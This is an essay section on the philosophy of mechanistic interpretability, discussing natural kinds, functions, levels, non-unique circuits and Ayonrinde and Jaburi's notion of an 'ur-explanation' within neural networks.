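Boundaries also matter when researchers sort mechanisms into types. According to one theory of natural kinds, such as species, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that scientists rely partly on convention when they decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He therefore doubts that looking for mechanisms can objectively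 settle disputes about kinds.

The same doubt applies to using circuits to determine whether refusing out of caution and refusing out of ignorance are one behaviour. If the two have different causes but share a last step, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to count them as one. Similarly, Sun's correlations between soft circuits for addition are facts about the model, but the number of mechanisms counted depends on how high a correlation someone chooses to require.

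Craver says that convention only partly determines how mechanisms are divided. In six of the small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained, for instance, copying and memorized recall relied on different parts. Any standard loose enough to treat those as one mechanism would be useless for predicting what an ablation does. In less clear cases, the answer can depend on the purpose. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour should count two mechanisms as different if disabling one leaves the other working, however similar their parts.

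According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stuart Glennan and Phyllis Illari similarly argue that we can sort mechanisms by their phenomena, parts, activities, organization or history, and that all of these groupings have an objective basis. Two models trained on the same text might then have mechanisms that are the same type when sorted by phenomenon but different types when sorted by parts, and neither classification would be wrong.

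### Functions and levels

In 2013 Craver made a similar claim about functions. He argued that when we give a part a function, we place it in a larger mechanism that interests us. One physiologist may describe the kidney as part of the mechanism that regulates blood pressure, and another as part of the mechanism that controls the body's balance of water and salt. Both descriptions must fit the causal facts, but neither gives the kidney's one true function. "Name mover" is a label of this kind, since it describes what a head does in the circuit for a particular task.

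In *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2023) argue that anyone who thinks functions depend on our interests has to give up realism about levels too. Mechanists usually picture mechanisms as nested, so that the parts of one are themselves smaller mechanisms. Craver and Bechtel hold that causes operate only between things at the same level, because a whole consists of its parts rather than causing them to act. We therefore have to know which causal interactions count before we can say what is on which level. But if we pick out those interactions by giving parts functions, and functions depend on our interests, then levels do too.

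For example, Dewhurst and Isaac compare two ways neurons affect one another. At a synapse, one neuron signals to another by releasing a chemical, so the two are on the same level. In ephaptic coupling, the electromagnetic field of a group of neurons changes the firing of a single neuron. Dewhurst and Isaac treat the field as a whole made up of the group's activity, which puts it one level above the neurons in the group and on the same level as the neuron it affects. Suppose neuron 1 signals to neuron 2 across a synapse, and neuron 2 belongs to a group whose field affects neuron 1. The two neurons are on the same level in the explanation of the synapse, but on different levels in the explanation of the field.

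Chiang and colleagues demonstrated the phenomenon in 2019 by cutting through hippocampal tissue so that synapses could play no part. Slow waves of activity still spread. But the example may not support Dewhurst and Isaac's argument. One could argue that the neurons cause the field but are not parts of it, in which case the field and all the neurons are on one level and the conflict disappears.

Even if the example works, much of realism still holds. Dewhurst and Isaac accept that causal interactions and part-whole relations can both be real. They argue that only the neat alignment between the two depends on perspective. In the end they disagree, with one accepting this more limited realism and the other preferring to look for functions that don't depend on our interests.

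The thinner realism covers much of what circuit researchers claim. Whether a head in layer 10 uses what a head in layer 7 added to the residual stream is a fact about the model. Levels become a problem when researchers group or divide heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed attention layers into pieces, they found that a piece typically spans several heads and that one head can contain fragments of many pieces. Neither unit fits inside the other, so an explanation in terms of heads and one in terms of pieces could both be accurate without fitting into a single hierarchy.

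Training may also supply functions that don't depend on us. Dewhurst and Isaac point out that Justin Garson's theory of functions counts learning, as well as evolution, as a kind of selection. On this theory, if training kept a head's behavior because it lowered the loss, that behavior is the head's function. For head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, the best candidate would be copy suppression, which explained most of the head's average effect on the loss. Making the right name less likely in sentences about gifts would be a poor candidate, because such sentences are rare in ordinary text. This evidence is indirect, since a behavior's present benefit doesn't prove that training kept it for that reason. Knowing a head's function also wouldn't settle where to stop adding edges to a circuit, though it would give researchers a reason to prefer one phenomenon to another.

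However, the theory implies that if someone wrote down exactly the same weights without training, the network would behave identically but its heads would have no functions of this kind. Mechanists who think a system's present organization explains its behavior find this hard to accept.

### Several circuits for one task

The experiments on redundancy seem to show that a task can have more than one circuit. Chen and colleagues, for example, found two accurate circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small that shared only about 4 per cent of their edges. We might have expected one circuit per task if, once our interests have selected a phenomenon, the facts determine what is relevant to it.

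This is partly because they had specified the task loosely, by asking only for the right answer. But even a stricter requirement allowed different circuits, so the perspectival realist needs a further reply.

One reply is that a part can be relevant without being in every circuit. Kaiser describes a definition of this kind that some philosophers have adapted from J. L. Mackie's account of causes. By this definition, a component can't produce the phenomenon by itself, but it is a necessary member of some set of parts that is sufficient, though not necessary, for the phenomenon. In the invented network, heads A and B supply the same signal and head C needs only one copy. Neither A nor C can do the job alone, but {A, C} can. The set {A, C} isn't necessary, because {B, C} would also work. A, B and C are therefore all relevant, and an idle head D is not. Kaiser notes that such definitions have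 trouble excluding parts that merely accompany the phenomenon, but ablation can rule out many such parts in a network.

A bolder reply is that the whole set of adequate circuits is the objective fact. Once researchers fix the prompts, units, ablation and threshold, every possible circuit either passes or fails. For the three heads, the circuits that pass are {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The full list shows that C is indispensable and that A and B can replace each other, which no single circuit would reveal. Méloux and colleagues produced such a list of 85 circuits for their small XOR network.

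This reply is true, but it doesn't show that the circuits that pass the test are mechanisms of the intact network. The set of circuits with an even number of edges is just as objective, and nobody thinks those circuits are all mechanisms. A circuit is a mechanism of the intact network only if the network uses it, and passing a test with everything else switched off doesn't establish that. For example, removing Chen and colleagues' first circuit left most of the second in place but still ruined the model's accuracy.

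Which edges are indispensable also depends on the threshold, which researchers choose. In the nine-edge network, 78 sets of edges keep at least 80 per cent of the score, and only edges 1 and 2 are in all of them. Edge 3 is in the smallest of these sets, but removing it alone leaves 85 per cent of the score. At a threshold of 95 per cent, 14 sets remain, and all of them contain edges 1 to 4. In a language model, researchers see only the adequate circuits that their searches happen to return.

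Perspectival realism is therefore compatible with non-unique circuits, because there can be a fact about what each part does even when more than one set of parts is sufficient for the phenomenon. Non-unique circuits do refute a strong reading of Glennan's law on which each phenomenon has exactly one sufficient set.

The XOR network poses a harder problem. Its neurons matched the intermediate steps of two different algorithms, so knowing which parts are relevant isn't enough to determine what they compute.

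### Explanations that the network already contains

Interpretability's strongest realist claim is that trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network that does well on new data must have captured some of the regularities in its training data, and the internal structure that captures them is the reason for its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation".

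This gives a stricter standard than ordinary faithfulness, which compares only outputs. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations there. The standard can exclude circuits that pass a test of outputs alone. In the three-head example, {A, C} gives the right answer but puts only one copy of the signal in the residual stream, while the intact network has two. The circuit {A, B, C} matches the stream exactly, so it is the better explanation.

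Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their view with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to support scientific realism. Scientific theories predict new observations, and this would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to networks, whose success on new data would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, arguing that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations layer by layer and interventions confirm that the network uses them.

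The first step is a good reason to think there is structure to find, but it provides little evidence about boundaries, because a network could represent the world accurately with redundant or overlapping parts. The second step is more convincing when the success is more surprising. A search that compares thousands of candidates will usually find one that fits the prompts it used, so only success on new prompts or untried interventions would be hard to attribute to luck.

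Few explanations have met the stricter standard so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of success is a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They accept that some other explanations match less well. They also think the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues may be evidence of explanatory faithfulness, but warn that the significance levels in use may be far too weak. But those tests compare scores, so a circuit could pass them and still reach its answers by different steps.

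Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument doesn't support this, because two explanations can predict equally well, as the two algorithms did for the XOR network. A realist could insist that the network really computes only one of the algorithms, but would have to say what fact, other than predictive success, decides between them.

Their own account of explanation makes uniqueness harder to defend. They agree that researchers can interpret a network only to some level of precision, and that both the level and the measure of precision depend on what the researchers want. The choice of measure can change which explanation is closer to the network. Suppose two activations are 2.0 and 0.5. One explanation predicts 2.0 and 0.2, and another predicts 1.8 and 0.3. The first has the smaller total error, 0.3 against 0.4, but the second has the smaller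 maximum error, 0.2 against 0.3.

Perfect precision doesn't solve the problem either. A complete record of the network's calculation on a prompt matches every activation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers therefore have to leave something out, and they face the same decision as the two teams with nine edges.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are therefore closer to perspectival realism than their talk of extracting explanations suggests. They define an ur-explanation relative to a distribution of inputs, so somebody has to choose the inputs first. A narrow choice can hide what a part of the network does, as it did with head 10.7.
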